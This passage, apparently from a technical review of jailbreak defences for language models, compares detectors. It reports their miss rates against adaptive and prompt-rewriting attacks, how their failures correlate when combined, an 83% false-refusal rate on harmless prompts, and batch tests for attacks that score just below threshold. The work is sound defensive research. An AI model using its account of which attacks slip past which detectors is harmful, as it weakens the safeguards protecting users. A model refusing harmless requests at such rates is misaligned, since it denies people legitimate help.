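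Alotaibi and Ahmed found a similar weakness in their middle-layer probe. On Vicuna, it blocked 89 of 100 plain harmful prompts but none of 100 prompts from an attack adapted to it. On Llama 2, it blocked 94 of the plain prompts and 49 of the adapted ones. Min and colleagues did not test LCF against jailbreak prompts adapted to it, so its detection rates don't show how well it would detect them.

### Combining dissimilar detectors

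An operator can run several detectors and block a prompt if any of them flags it. This helps most when they miss different attacks. If two detectors have miss rates m₁ and m₂, and their misses have a correlation ρ, then:

share missed by both = m₁m₂ + ρ · √(m₁(1 − m₁) · m₂(1 − m₂))

Two detectors that each miss 20% of attacks would together miss 4% if their misses were unrelated. If their misses had a correlation of 0.5, they would together miss 12%.

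Alotaibi and Ahmed measured how strongly the failures of seven safeguards on Vicuna were correlated. They attacked each safeguard separately and recorded which of 100 harmful requests produced a harmful answer. One safeguard was a guard model, a separate language model trained to recognise harmful prompts and answers. The correlations between pairs of the other six ranged from 0.49 to 0.65.

Two runs of the same attack with no safeguard had an average correlation of 0.62, so much of the overlap between safeguards probably arises because some requests are easier to get answered than others, not because the detectors share a flaw. Even so, an attacker who gets past one detector with an easy request has a good chance of getting past another.

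Wherever the comparison was precise enough to show a difference, the combined safeguards let more attacks through than expected from their separate results. They also refused 83% of harmless test prompts, compared with an expected 60%. Many of those prompts probably came from collections of innocent requests that sound harmful, so the rate on ordinary traffic should be lower. Even so, this many false refusals would make the combination hard to use.

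The guard model alone cut the attack's success rate from 74% to 3%, while none of the other six detectors brought it below 65%. When Alotaibi and Ahmed switched to an attack in which another model rewrites the prompt, 19% of attempts succeeded against the guard model, even though this attack used about a thirtieth of the earlier one's search effort. Adding more detectors therefore doesn't remove the need to test the strongest one against several kinds of attack.

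Combining detectors works better when they use different evidence. In the same study, a windowed likelihood filter, which is similar to windowed perplexity, blocked every prompt with a fixed gibberish suffix but none of the fluent attacks. This is also why windowed perplexity complements MTK so well on SAA prompts.

The classifier and active monitoring from Piet and colleagues also complement each other, since the classifier examines a prompt's wording and active monitoring examines its effects. Of the jailbreaks the classifier missed, 57% produced harmful output, and active monitoring caught three quarters of those. It therefore caught about 43% of the classifier's misses.

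Using both methods raised the detection rate from 99.8% to 99.9% and the false-positive rate from 1.0% to 1.1%. Active monitoring alone has a false-positive rate of about 1%, so the two methods seem to flag mostly the same harmless prompts. If their false positives were unrelated, using both would flag almost 2% of harmless prompts.

### Testing prompts in batches

An operator can check whether a batch of prompts contains too many fairly high scores, instead of judging each prompt alone. This could reveal attacks that score just below the threshold, as most AutoDAN prompts do with MTK on Mistral.

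For example, suppose an operator counts how many of 1,000 prompts score above the level that 10% of harmless prompts exceed. An entirely harmless batch would have about 100 such prompts, with a standard deviation of about 9.5. If 50 of the 1,000 were attacks that scored just below the usual threshold, the count would rise to about 145. That is 4.7 standard deviations above the average for a harmless batch, even though the detector might not have flagged any of the 50.

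The test is much weaker when attacks are rare. If a share p of the prompts are attacks and all of them score above the 10% level, the batch needs about 1/p² prompts for the expected rise to reach three standard deviations. That is about 400 prompts if 5% are attacks and a million if 0.1% are.

In such large batches, small changes in harmless traffic can look like an attack. If the share of harmless prompts above the level rose from 10% to 10.1%, a batch of a million would contain 1,000 extra high scores, more than the 900 that the attacks would add. These calculations also assume independent prompts, and they are not measured results for MTK or any other detector.

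Grouping prompts by account makes the test more practical. If a fifth of one user's prompts are attacks, the same formula gives a batch size of only about 25. An operator could also group prompts that share most of their text, since many people reuse the same exploit with different payloads.

Reusing an exploit also gives active monitoring several chances to catch it. With a 40% detection rate for AutoDAN, an exploit would escape detection in all five uses about 8% of the time (0.6⁵) if it were used five times and the chances were independent. They aren't fully independent, because if the system fails to separate an exploit from one payload, it may also fail with the next. A batch test can't identify which prompts are attacks, so the operator still needs a person or a second detector to examine the group before blocking anyone.
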